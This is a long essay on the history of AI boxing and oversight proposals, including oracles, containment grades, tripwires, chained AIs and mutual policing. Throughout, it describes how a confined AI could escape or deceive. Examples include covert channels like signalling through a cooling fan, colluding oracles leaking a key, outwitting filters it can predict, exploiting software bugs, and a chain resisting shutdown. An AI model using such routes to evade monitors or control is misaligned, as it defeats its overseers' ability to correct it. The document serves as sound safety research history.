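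Building the oracle before weaker AIs makes sense if the first useful AI is already at least as clever as a person. Reliable weaker AIs would then be one benefit of having an oracle, and would arrive too late to help guard it. Having the oracle certify a weaker AI as safe also relies on the very AI that people are trying to control, as did Good's proposal for a docile machine that would tell people how to control it. The operators need the certificate only because they cannot judge the weaker AI themselves, so they cannot judge the certificate either. Limiting how much the oracle can output does not help, because a false "safe" takes only one bit.

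The oracle's reasons for its verdict might help if it could give them in a form people can check. The notes in *Superintelligence 15* describe the difficulty in a related case, where an AI previews the results of a plan before carrying it out. The AI can't describe the whole future in one conversation, so it has to summarise, and people will notice a subtle flaw only if the AI draws their attention to it. An oracle describing another AI's design would also have to choose which details to include, and a dishonest one would leave out the important ones. A formal proof would avoid this problem because a simple program can check each step, but somebody would first have to define "safe" mathematically.

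### The 2017 refinement

In the companion paper, Armstrong mentioned the more exotic possibility of making an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers on people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong 2017, with Xavier O'Rorke as co-author of the later version) developed this idea into a specific design. The design keeps the sealed box and the oracle of unlimited intelligence, and treats the danger as a problem in cryptography.

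A woman named Alice questions the oracle. Some argument would persuade her to open the box, and the longer a message is, the more likely it is to contain such an argument. Persuasion is hard to model, so Armstrong replaced the argument with a secret key and added an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees. The oracle gets its maximum reward if Eve learns the key. Alice has to get useful answers without letting the key through, and she doesn't know how long the key is.

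One solution is the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a mechanism erases the answer before it leaves the box. An automatic system keeps a copy inside, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The oracle is rewarded only in these cases, so it gains nothing by influencing whoever reads its other answers.

The scoring rule gives the oracle its highest expected score when it predicts honestly. Let F be the quantity that Alice asks about, such as next year's price of copper, and let o be the oracle's prediction. The score is −(F − o)², so larger errors lower it more. Write m for the average value of F in cases of erasure and v for its variance, the usual measure of its spread. The expected score after an erasure is then −v − (m − o)². The oracle cannot change m or v, since nobody has seen its prediction,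 so it does best by setting o equal to m. This holds even if erasures are rare, because their rarity shrinks all the possible rewards in the same proportion.

Armstrong tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Their average profits ranged from 23 for the first down to −2 for the last. When a prediction became public, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 earned 7.8 if the public prediction was 6.

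A network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have had an incentive to exaggerate. For the same company, it could predict a profit of 10.5, and publishing that prediction would make the profit 4.2 plus 6.3, or exactly 10.5. (Armstrong wrote that no public prediction could come true unless the profit was zero, but this one would.) He trained the network only on erased predictions, and its errors on those fell. Its errors on public predictions leveled off because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

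That mismatch can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to know what will go wrong if they don't hear the warning, so they can prevent it. The paper also offers a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

A counterfactual oracle needs no interpreter because Alice asks only questions that an automatic system can score. She has to specify the quantity fully in advance so that the system can measure it without her. Armstrong noted that she could supply some of the scores herself, but she would need great discipline to do so dispassionately after the oracle's answer had been erased. She must also not ask the question again straight after an erasure, because the oracle's prediction would then no longer be about a world without its answer. The design is much better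 suited to predicting the price of copper than to giving two pages of reasons for a new drug.

The other solution extends throttling. Alice gives the oracle a list of permitted answers, short enough that choosing one cannot convey the key. The list might contain a thousand research projects, and the oracle picks the one most likely to succeed. Alice funds that project and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice does better. She can judge success however she likes, so this design allows vaguer questions than the counterfactual one. But the safe length of the list depends on the length of the key, which she can only estimate. Armstrong thought that very little output might be dangerous if the box was badly built, but that it might take a great deal if the oracle had to convince a big group of sceptical outsiders who each held a veto.

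Alice can't safely get around the limit by dividing a question between two oracles, either. Suppose the key is six bits long and she faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the others. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door and another for the second. Each digit has ten possible values, so it carries a little over three bits, and the two oracles can send the key together though neither could alone. They don't have to communicate, because each can work out what the other would do. This also weakens the 2012 hope that oracles kept apart would fail to agree on a lie. Armstrong's remedy was to ask questions in stages, checking each answer and giving the reward before asking the next.

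The 2017 rules let Alice run automated tests on the oracle's response before she receives it, and refuse it if it fails. Neither of Armstrong's designs requires these tests to interpret the response. The counterfactual oracle needs a mechanism that compares a prediction with an outcome, and the oracle with a list needs one that checks that its answer is on the list.

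## Confinement as a computer security problem, 2010 to 2017

Armstrong took the ideas of a secret key and an eavesdropper from cryptography. Other researchers borrowed from computer security the practice of running untrusted programs without letting them pass information to outsiders. Their work started from a philosopher's thought experiment, and by 2017 it had produced a list of existing security tools that AI developers could adapt.

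### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity" in a talk in October 2009 and published a longer account in 2010. By "singularity" he meant the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. The blog post *The leakproof singularity* (2009) records the rules he gave his audience. Developers should create the AI in a simulated world, leave it no "red pill" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give it no input from outside, and go slowly. People would watch the simulation, but the AIs inside would be unable to see how the watchers reacted.

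Chalmers wanted developers to find out whether an AI was benign before they gave it access to the real world. One version of his plan runs the simulated physics and the AIs' minds as separate processes, as many computer games do. An AI that examined its simulated body would find no brain in it, and it would have trouble improving itself because it could not reach the program that did its thinking.

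Chalmers then objected to his own plan on the grounds that a simulation that leaks nothing affects no one and is therefore useless. Once people observe the simulation, information reaches them, and they have the power to open it. An AI that can talk to them could list the diseases it would cure if they let it out, and one that can't talk but has read human texts could work out what its observers hope to see and act it out. Developers therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, but they can't do this completely because the quirks of the simulated world they designed are evidence about them. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that the method might still give people time to study less advanced systems.

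Nobody knew how much an AI could learn from such scraps. Babcock and colleagues contrasted two views. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligence could infer much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation. They also pointed out that an AI kept ignorant of people could not learn what they value, although the same information would help it manipulate them.

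Chalmers's observers were human. He discussed weaker AIs, and AIs that restrain other AIs, only in other parts of his argument. He thought there was perhaps a case for first building limited AIs that answer questions and have no goals of their own, as a step towards less limited ones. He also suggested giving early AIs a strong aversion to building successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. When he asked whether an intelligence explosion would happen, he noted that AIs already more capable than people might control a new AI that aimed to start one.

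These remarks contain most of the elements of a screening model: a weaker AI, time to examine it, and the idea that one AI can restrain another. Chalmers did not combine them. He treated the limited AIs as a temporary stage and the controlling AIs as a reason the intelligence explosion might stall.

### Yampolskiy's confinement problem

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) restated Chalmers's ideal as a computer security problem. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson had asked how users of a shared computer could be sure that a program working on their confidential data did not leak it. Blocking the program's official outputs isn't enough, because the program may signal through something that wasn't designed as a channel. Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem is to restrict an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through official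 or hidden channels, unless the people in charge authorise it.

Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Even a fan that changes between two speeds only once a minute could carry 1,440 bits a day, or 180 characters of text. That is about 45 times as much information as the twenty three-way answers that Armstrong's throttled oracle might give.

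An AI box differs from Lampson's shared computer because an AI's message can do harm even when it reaches only the person who asked for it. Confidential data do harm when they reach someone who should not have them, so preventing every leak solves Lampson's problem. In an AI box, the official channel remains even if engineers close every hidden one, and Chalmers's objection applies to it in full.

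Yampolskiy therefore tried to limit what the official channel could carry. He graded communication with an AI into levels by how much information it shares, and proposed that people ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer unaided given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer and thinks they are equally likely to work, but each takes about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first, and the AI answers with a single bit.

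If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who picks at random finds it after three years half the time and after six years otherwise, or four and a half years on average. With an honest AI's answer, the scientist finds it in three years, and with a dishonest AI that always names the wrong cure, it takes six. Asking the AI therefore saves or loses at most a year and a half on average.

This limit holds only if the two cures differ in nothing except whether they work. If one also required a large network of automated laboratories, for example, the AI could choose it for that reason, and one bit is enough to make the choice. Yampolskiy wanted a group of experts to review each question first, but they would have to spot any such difference themselves. Allowing only safe questions also makes an oracle much less useful. A chemist who wanted a new drug could ask only which of two known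 compounds to test first. People who had gained several years from such advice would probably press for looser restrictions on questions, and nothing in the protocol prevents them from getting their way.

Yampolskiy required all supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI to go through programs, but he wanted these programs to be unintelligent and to have no means of releasing it. Although he dismissed Yudkowsky's AI-box games as unscientific, he too distrusted human guards. Gizmodo reported that he wanted the security to be technological because a sophisticated AI might blackmail or befriend a guard. An unintelligent program can't be blackmailed or befriended, but like Armstrong's "dumb" watcher, it can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

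The inability to interpret an AI's answers matters less in Yampolskiy's protocol, because a one-bit answer, like a "yes" from an oracle with restricted output, doesn't need interpretation. Human experts judge the question before the AI receives it, and simple programs relay the answer.

A program too simple to be persuaded can still have bugs that make it easy to break. In slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock points out that even ordinary programs for displaying text have contained flaws that let the text run commands on the computer.

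### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) shifted the focus from questioning a finished superintelligence to testing an experimental artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers test such a system partly to learn whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the test may be dangerous too.

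They illustrated this with an AI trained only to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. A capable system would explore the whole game, including its programming errors, some of which human players have used to skip levels or reach the end screen. It could exploit these errors to set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's memory, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If a larger score were possible outside the game, the AI would have a reason to break out of the game and then out of the software running it. Its goal doesn't involve harming anyone and it never speaks to a gatekeeper, so the human resolve that Yudkowsky tested would be irrelevant.

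A container for such tests has to block unintended channels, keep parallel experiments from communicating, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and let researchers repeat a run exactly. It also has to protect the log files, so that a programmer inspecting the AI sees the computation it performed rather than a version the AI has altered. Disconnecting the computer from the internet does not protect the logs. Any screening model that read an AI's records would depend on this protection, because it could not judge a record that the AI had rewritten.

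Babcock and colleagues thought some of earlier researchers' proposed measures were too burdensome for competitive projects. They sorted containment into three grades by the burden it places on developers, and added more examples in 2017.

| Grade | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like that of using a software library | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines, an off switch within reach |
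| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience, but within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, independent supervision in real time, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | A severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

A sandbox restricts which files and functions a program can use, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the intermediate steps are unreadable without the key. It is very secure in theory, but so slow that few developers would want to run a large AI that way. It would also make the AI's plans harder to monitor as they form, since the monitor would need the key.

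In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought that the AI research of the day needed only light containment, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything more. The main purpose of this containment was to hold an AI long enough for its developers to notice a breakthrough. Babcock and colleagues did not expect it to stop a superintelligence. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtual machine they checked had had critical flaws in the previous two years. They recommended nesting several dissimilar barriers, with alarms in the outer ones, so that an AI that broke the first barrier would set off an alarm before it reached the last.

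The 2017 guidelines contain several measures that resemble parts of a screening model. A "content filter" would check the data that researchers give to the AI for anything it could use against them, but the researcher would make the final decision. An alarm system might have to censor its own reports, because a full account of what the AI had done could carry a message to the person reading it. The closest to a screening model is the real-time supervision listed under medium containment. Babcock and colleagues wanted it to be external and redundant, and to undergo varied drills, but they did not specify whether the supervisors would be people or programs.

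### A prisoner that finds every flaw

The 2017 guidelines also explain why the middle of this table had been empty. Earlier work on containment had generally assumed that the AI was superintelligent. Designers must then treat any theoretically possible flaw as one the AI will find and use. They can accept only a container that they have strong theoretical reasons to think is impossible to bypass, which means heavy containment.

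Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, expected an AI of roughly human ability to become superhuman soon afterwards. If they were right, a box designed for a human-level AI would soon hold a superhuman one, and building the box would be largely wasted effort.

A safeguard that usually works looks useless to designers who assume that a boxed AI can predict when it will fail. Suppose a program reads every message from the AI and fails to recognise one harmful message in a hundred. If the AI cannot tell which messages will pass, the program stops 99 per cent of its harmful messages. An AI that can predict the program's verdicts sends only harmful messages that will pass, so the program stops none of them. Designers who assume the AI can do this will see no difference between a program that misses one harmful message in a hundred and one that misses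 half.

For an AI between these extremes, the result depends on what the operators do when they catch it. If they shut it down after the first harmful message the program detects, an AI that guesses blindly has a one per cent chance of success. If they only delete the message and let the AI continue, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one message through in a hundred attempts and a 95 per cent chance in three hundred. A fallible program is therefore useful against an AI that cannot predict it, provided that somebody acts on the program's warnings. Researchers who considered only a superintelligent AI had no reason to work this out.

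Babcock and colleagues thought their predecessors' focus on heavy containment for the worst case was sensible, because people easily misjudge both the risk and the difficulty. But they objected that in a race between developers, a team that adopted heavy containment would fall behind, so responsible teams needed containment they could use without losing ground. They also noted that experts disagreed about whether AI would pass human ability gradually or suddenly. If the rise was gradual, people could learn about a system's behaviour by experiment, and a container good enough for a human-level AI would be useful for some time.

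### Semantic and technical tripwires

Babcock and colleagues divided tripwires into two kinds. A technical tripwire responds to how a program runs, regardless of what the program is thinking about. It might stop an AI that has changed its own code, or detect code running where none should be. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, and might stop an AI that has begun planning to deceive its developers.

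They compared a semantic tripwire to an "assert" statement, a line of code that halts the program if some condition is false. Babcock's slides give a technical example, which asserts that the program's data structures are not corrupt, and a semantic one, which asserts that the AI is not planning to take over the world.

A programmer can write the technical check because corruption has a definition that a computer can test. To write the semantic check, the programmer has to know how the AI represents a plan, where it stores the plan, and which patterns in memory stand for taking over the world. This is easy in a simple chess program, where the plan is a list of moves in a known place. But nobody had yet developed most of the algorithms that a real AGI would use, so nobody knew its data structures. Babcock and colleagues concluded that designing the contents of semantic tripwires was not yet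 feasible, and advised researchers to work on technical tripwires instead.

This conclusion was reasonable for an AI's internal workings, but the AI's plans might also show in what it writes. A tripwire that read the output would not depend on the data structures of the system that produced it, though it would have to understand ordinary language. No program did that well in 2017, but language models later changed the prospects for such tripwires.

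A working tripwire can also fail because developers ignore or disable it, which Babcock and colleagues warned might happen if it seemed to raise false alarms. This is a serious problem even at low error rates. If a tripwire wrongly stops one run in a thousand, it will interrupt a laboratory that makes 10,000 runs a day ten times daily, and after a few weeks a real alarm will look like another false one.

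### AI guards on Turchin's list

By 2021, the literature on boxing included proposals for AI guards. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than fifty ideas for confining an AI and arranged them in layers, like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. "Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI starts to work against its owners. The part of the list headed "AI to control AI" includes an "output gatekeeper AI", which would compare the answers of several AIs, check the main AI's output for known kinds of failure, and perhaps calculate the consequences of acting on that output.

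Several other systems would work alongside the gatekeeper. An input gatekeeper would examine people's commands before the main AI received them, and might refuse a dangerous command or ask for it to be reworded. A simple neural network would learn the main AI's normal patterns of activity and report any change. A more general AI, perhaps a computer emulation of a human mind, would judge the main AI's actions in ethically difficult cases. Another program, a semantic tripwire, would search the main AI's "thought stream" for signs of treachery, on the theory that an AI must think of hiding its thoughts before it can hide them. Turchin conceded that the machine-learning systems of the time had no thought stream to read, so the tripwire would need some tool to interpret them.

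Turchin thought the input gatekeeper should be a narrow AI, built for a single kind of task and with fairly simple reasoning, so that nobody would have to ensure its safety as well. Trusting a gatekeeper because it is weak makes more sense for a program that checks commands against a list of known mistakes than for one that calculates the consequences of an oracle's advice, which takes a good deal of understanding. Turchin gave the output gatekeeper only a few lines and did not say what sort of system could do the harder job of calculating consequences. He was writing a year after the release of GPT-3, a language model that he called the most powerful AI of 2020 and used to illustrate how easily a program of that size could leak out of a box.

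The layers are meant to make up for one another's weaknesses. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. Turchin acknowledged Yudkowsky's objection that an agent powerful enough to get through one layer may be powerful enough to get through them all. If the layers always failed together, the chance of all four failing would be one in ten, the same as for a single layer.

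Turchin thought his layers might hold an AI of about human level but would probably not hold a superintelligence, and that people should use them to prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent. His list includes simple AI guards because he designed it for a roughly human-level AI, which they might sometimes catch.

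## Armstrong's chain of AIs and other early proposals for AI watchers

Between 2007 and 2014, several writers did propose that AIs should watch other AIs. One of them was Armstrong, who wrote a paper in which a series of AIs links people to a superintelligence, and each AI vouches for the next one up. Five years later, he and his co-authors rejected an interpreter AI for oracles.

### From people up to a "GodAI"

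Armstrong (2008) introduced *Chaining God* to the SL4 list and asked for criticism, particularly for a section on how it could be wrong. He assumed that self-improving AI was possible, would go far beyond anything people can imagine, and would have a basic understanding of people and their language. The problem was how to give it a moral system. He didn't think a single wish could do this, or even coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

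Armstrong conceded that it seems ridiculous for limited humans to guide what he called a "GodAI". He proposed building up to it in stages. People start with a seed AI simple enough for them to understand, and check that they can trust it. This AI copies itself and improves the copy, but only as far as it can still understand the result. If it finds the copy trustworthy, the copy improves a copy of its own, and so on up to the GodAI. In *AGI Chaining*, an early version of a wiki entry on the paper, Altair explains that each AI stays at its own level after producing its successor so that it can still communicate with its makers.

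Patients rely on a similar chain. Someone who can't tell a good surgeon from a bad one may ask a family doctor to recommend a specialist, and then ask the specialist to recommend a surgeon. The doctor and the specialist each know enough to judge the next person in the chain.

The GodAI would work out what would happen under various moral systems, and people would decide whether they could accept the result. Armstrong thought this suited human abilities, because people often have little idea what a decision will lead to but are good at judging the outcome. For example, few people could predict what a century under the rule "prevent every avoidable death" would be like. If they were told that the rule would end mountaineering, motorcycles and risky surgery, most could say whether they wanted to live under it.

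A dishonest GodAI, like a dishonest oracle, could omit from its description anything people would object to. The chain could prevent this if the AI one step down, which is nearly as clever, noticed the dishonesty and reported it.

In a seminar abstract, Armstrong proposed working step by step and replacing the question of how to make an AI friendly with the "somewhat easier problem of trust". A friendly AI, in Yudkowsky's terms, acts for human benefit, so its designers have to know what benefits people, while a trustworthy AI only has to be honest with them as they work that out. Trust may well be easier because people who disagree about values can still agree about honesty, which is also why Armstrong later came to prefer oracles.

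Like a screening model, the chain puts weaker AIs between people and a powerful one. But each AI in the chain checks whether the one above it is trustworthy, and the scheme succeeds only if the AI at every level is. A screening model checks individual messages, so it can be useful even if the operators assume that the AI writing them is hostile.

### Delays, restarts and invisible breaks

The chain is slow because each AI may improve its successor only as far as it can still understand that successor, supervision at every level takes time, and after a failure the developers have to start again from an AI that people can understand. Altair adds the delay of waiting for consent from the bottom of the chain before the top may act. If the GodAI thinks a million times faster than people, as Vinge's prisoner did, a committee that takes a day to consent delays it by about 2,700 years of its own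 time, which a competing project without a chain could use.

*AGI Chaining* (TerminalAwareness, Sotala and Altair), the later version of the wiki entry, says Armstrong thought the chain unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values. Armstrong told the mailing list that he wanted a very good, non-lethal solution, not the ideal one. He called the procedure political, because the result depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it. He also thought the procedure would still work if the top AI turned out to have limited intelligence.

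The wiki entry lists the failures that Armstrong considered. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another AI is untrustworthy, the developers should have the chain collect diagnostic information and then start from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can stop them from doing it, they can only negotiate and hope. If attempts keep failing, or an AI reports that the chain is holding back further progress, they can either accept that limit, having at least done some safe research, or accept an untrustworthy AI. TerminalAwareness and colleagues write that "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks without anyone noticing.

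Restarting makes an unnoticed break more likely. Suppose that one chain in ten is trustworthy, that trustworthy chains always pass the checks, and that the checks catch nine in ten untrustworthy chains. On the first attempt, the developers have a 10 per cent chance of getting a trustworthy chain, a 9 per cent chance of accepting an untrustworthy one, and an 81 per cent chance of having to start again. If they continue until a chain passes, the chance that it is untrustworthy is 9 in 19, or 47 per cent. The diagnostic information can lower this figure if the developers use it to remove the cause of each failure, but can raise it if they learn only how to build chains that pass.

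### Ten links at 95 per cent

A longer chain can fail at more points. Suppose ten links connect people to the superintelligence, and the overseer at each link judges the next AI correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each overseer would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

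A link that rejects a trustworthy successor wastes time but does no harm. Suppose one new AI in ten is untrustworthy, and each link misses 5 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. Each step then has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting in an untrustworthy AI, and ten steps have a chance of about 5 per cent. This risk is much lower than the first calculation suggests, but it depends on how often the process produces untrustworthy AIs, which nobody knew. Letting in one untrustworthy AI is enough to make the chain unreliable, because that AI then judges its own successor.

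Developers could use fewer links, but each would have to judge an AI further above itself. If they use five links instead of ten, the capability gap between each judge and the AI it judges doubles. If each link's error rate stays at 5 per cent, the chance that all five are right rises to 77 per cent. If the error rate doubles, the chance is 59 per cent, about the same as with ten links. If it quadruples, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

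Suppose a gap of size g produces an error rate of cgᵏ, where c and k are constants. If a total gap G is divided equally among n links, each link has an error rate of c(G/n)ᵏ, and these rates, if small, add up to about cGᵏn¹⁻ᵏ. Adding links therefore makes the chain more reliable when k is greater than 1 and less reliable when k is less than 1. Nobody could estimate k in 2008, though researchers have since measured the success of chained oversight.

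The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but successive copies of one program would probably make correlated errors. Correlation makes a chain more reliable, because a chain needs every link to work. If all ten links erred on exactly the same attempts, all ten would be right 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. Turchin's layers become less reliable when their errors are correlated, because they need only one layer to work to stop an AI.

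Similarity also creates a risk that this arithmetic leaves out. Each AI judges an improved copy of itself, so an AI with a subtle fault in its values may see nothing wrong with the same fault in its successor.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Armstrong admitted that an AI might be unable to assess a smarter mind accurately, and that communication along the chain might break down. A small gap in intelligence makes the assessment easier, but a successor that is slightly cleverer overall could be much better at deception. However, the AI judging it has advantages that no human interviewer has, since it made the improvements itself and could in principle pause the successor, copy it, and ask each copy the same question in a different way.

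### The bottom link

Sotala and Yampolskiy's more serious objection is to the chain's reliance on its first AI, since every later verdict depends on it. They argue that building a first AI that can be trusted isn't necessarily any easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence. The chain may therefore replace one safe design problem with a harder version that involves many systems.

Sotala and Yampolskiy may overstate the difficulty in one respect. People can test an AI near their own level, survive many of its mistakes and correct them, while they might not get a second chance with a superintelligence. But testing helps only if the first AI can't hide its faults, and the one Sotala and Yampolskiy describe is slightly above human level, which may be enough to mislead its testers. Since the testers can't count on its weakness, they have to understand its workings well enough to identify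 its goals, knowledge that the people who proposed boxes lacked.

Altair's account starts with a simpler AI, a seed AI whose program people can follow. Such an AI might be too weak to deceive anyone, but it would have to be clever enough to decide whether its successor was trustworthy. In 2007 no program was both simple enough for its programmers to understand completely and able to judge another program's intentions.

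Two months after introducing the chain, Armstrong (2008), in *Slow-fast singularity*, proposed a single watcher weaker than the AIs it watched. He observed that most posts to SL4 assumed a "blindingly fast" singularity, but he was more worried about a world in which AIs above human level improve slowly and any of them might suddenly improve explosively. Competition in such a world would favour the less friendly AIs. He considered regulating AIs as governments regulate corporations, or letting governments lease out AIs with fixed moral codes, but companies could influence the law, and the governments that regulated least would gain most.

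Armstrong's own idea was a friendly "AI controller" whose only powers over other AIs would be to delete them and to suggest reinstating them with changes. Every other AI would have a short list of built-in commands. It would have to accept deletion, leave the controller's hardware and data collection alone, and hand over any data the controller requested. It would also have to consult the controller before acting in ways that could kill people or harm them irreversibly, and before doing any task once its intelligence had grown by a set amount. Finally, it would have to analyse another AI's behaviour on request, because the controller would probably be less intelligent than the AIs it regulated and would need help from smarter ones.

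The controller is closer to a screening model than the chain is, since it is a weaker AI that reviews what stronger ones do and can stop them. But Armstrong relied on it because it would be friendly, and he treated its limited intelligence as a drawback to work around. He assumed that researchers would have made progress on friendliness before anyone built it.

The controller also has no power over an AI that ignores the built-in commands. Designers who could guarantee obedience would have less need of a controller. Without that guarantee, the AI that most needs deleting is also the most likely to refuse. Armstrong was sure the proposal had many holes. He thought the main problem would be designing the controller, getting it politically accepted and keeping people from constantly tinkering with it.

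### Equals that police one another

Other writers avoided the problem of judging a smarter mind by having AIs of similar ability watch one another. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall expected companies and armed forces to build many AIs with different goals, some of them selfish or worse. He thought about a decade would pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people. He also thought moral AIs could track the behaviour of others in far more detail than people can, and cooperate with the honest ones.

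Hall based this hope partly on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held between computer programs. The programs repeatedly played a game in which a player scores highest by cheating a cooperative partner, but two cooperators each score more than two cheats. The winning program, tit-for-tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move.

In Axelrod's game, a player scores 3 points for a round in which both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, and 5 for cheating a cooperator. Let w be the chance that another round follows. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates scores 3/(1 − w) on average, and one who always cheats scores 5 + w/(1 − w). Constant cheating therefore does better only if w is below one half. An AI that will need its partners again has a reason to be honest with them, but one that expects to become strong enough to do without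 them is like a player in the last round. Hall gave a related warning that abilities might differ far more among AIs than among people, which could remove the pressure to return favours.

Sotala and Yampolskiy interpret Hall's moral AIs as keeping the unsafe ones in check. The chapter describes a mild check, in which honest AIs abandon the cheats and deal with one another.

Hall trusted the moral AIs because their designers would give them consciences and because he expected certain traits to survive self-improvement. In a related talk, *Ethics for Machines*, he called these traits invariants. They include a love of knowledge, a long planning horizon, the ability to guarantee one's own trustworthiness, and self-interest, which he included because an AI with something to lose has to consider how others will respond. He argued that cheating is more likely to be discovered in a world with many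 intelligent minds, so an AI that plans far ahead has more reason to be honest. But these traits mainly govern how AIs treat those who can help or punish them, and AIs that were honest with one another could still agree to disregard people.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described mutual policing more explicitly in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, and credited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the underlying idea. In a society of AIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power, if one started to misbehave, the others could correct it.

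This would work better if the AIs could inspect one another's thoughts. Goertzel and Pitt thought a system like Cyc would be ideal, because it stores knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so each copy could easily follow the others' reasoning. But most researchers doubted that such a system could reach general intelligence with a feasible amount of computing power. Goertzel and Pitt's own project, OpenCog, combined logical statements with parts that work more like neural networks. Each copy of OpenCog would learn its own concepts, so Goertzel and Pitt had designed a way to translate one copy's thoughts into another's terms, but they had not yet built it.

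Similarity makes it easier for AIs to police one another, but it makes the policing less useful because they may share the same flaws. If each of a hundred AIs has an independent 1 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, usually no more than two will be flawed, and the others can restrain them. If they all run the same program and the flaw would be in that program, there is a 1 per cent chance that all hundred are flawed, leaving no sound AI to restrain them.

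Sotala and Yampolskiy made this objection in general terms, arguing that a society of AIs guards against single members that go wrong, but not against a design fault in most of them. They concluded that mutual policing cannot ensure safety on its own, because it relies on some other method to give most of the AIs acceptable goals.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that their society could not protect itself against a member whose intelligence rose very suddenly and whose ethics changed as it did. They thought such a member might still have trouble taking over the resources the others controlled. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that a takeoff is "hard" only relative to whoever is trying to stop it. A network of AIs a hundred times more intelligent than any network of people could react to much faster changes, but a still more sophisticated AI might overcome that network.

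### Constrained designers and enhanced brains

All these watchers had to understand other minds, so they probably needed at least human intelligence. A watcher that intelligent might be able to deceive people, so they had to rely on its design or its values.

Omohundro's "safe-AI scaffolding" relies more on the AIs being weak. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, developers first build AIs that act only within tight, fixed limits. These AIs help develop formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, and help solve problems in designing more intelligent systems that are still safe.

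The early AIs are weaker than those they help to design, and we can trust them partly because of their limits, but we trust the stronger AIs because of the proof. A simple program can check a proof, so unlike Armstrong's chain, this plan doesn't need a trustworthy judge at every level. The weaker AIs do their work before the stronger one runs and don't have to read its answers.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly. They thought a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of those too. Proving something narrower, such as that a program never uses more than a set amount of memory, is much more realistic but does little to show whether the program's advice is safe.

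Bostrom suggested a hierarchy of brain emulations in *Superintelligence*. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Less enhanced emulations would oversee more enhanced ones, so each watcher would be weaker than the mind it watches, as in Armstrong's chain. But developers wouldn't have to program an emulation with human values, because it would start with those of the person whose brain they copied.

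An unenhanced emulation could also judge an enhanced copy of itself unusually well, because it would know how the copy had thought and what the copy had wanted before the enhancement. If the developers enhanced only a few emulations at a time and only slightly, the others could look for changes in character and would outnumber any that went wrong.

Trust in this hierarchy rests mainly on the character of the people being emulated. Organisations have far more experience of choosing people for responsible posts than of choosing a seed AI. But they have made many bad choices, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that emulations could be untrustworthy too. Even an unenhanced emulation would be as capable of deceiving its operators as the person it came from.

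## The forecast of a self-improving seed AI

Developers would have had to build and test each of these AI watchers before the AI it was meant to watch existed. Many writers on boxing doubted there would be time, because they expected a seed AI to become a superintelligence too quickly.

Researchers called this a hard takeoff. As Babcock and colleagues describe it, AI may improve steadily for a while, but after some critical point its abilities rise very rapidly. A soft takeoff has no such point, and the rise takes much time and effort.

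### How a seed AI would improve itself

Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion could start with a less capable machine than Good's, which already surpasses every person. In an early mailing-list post, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology.

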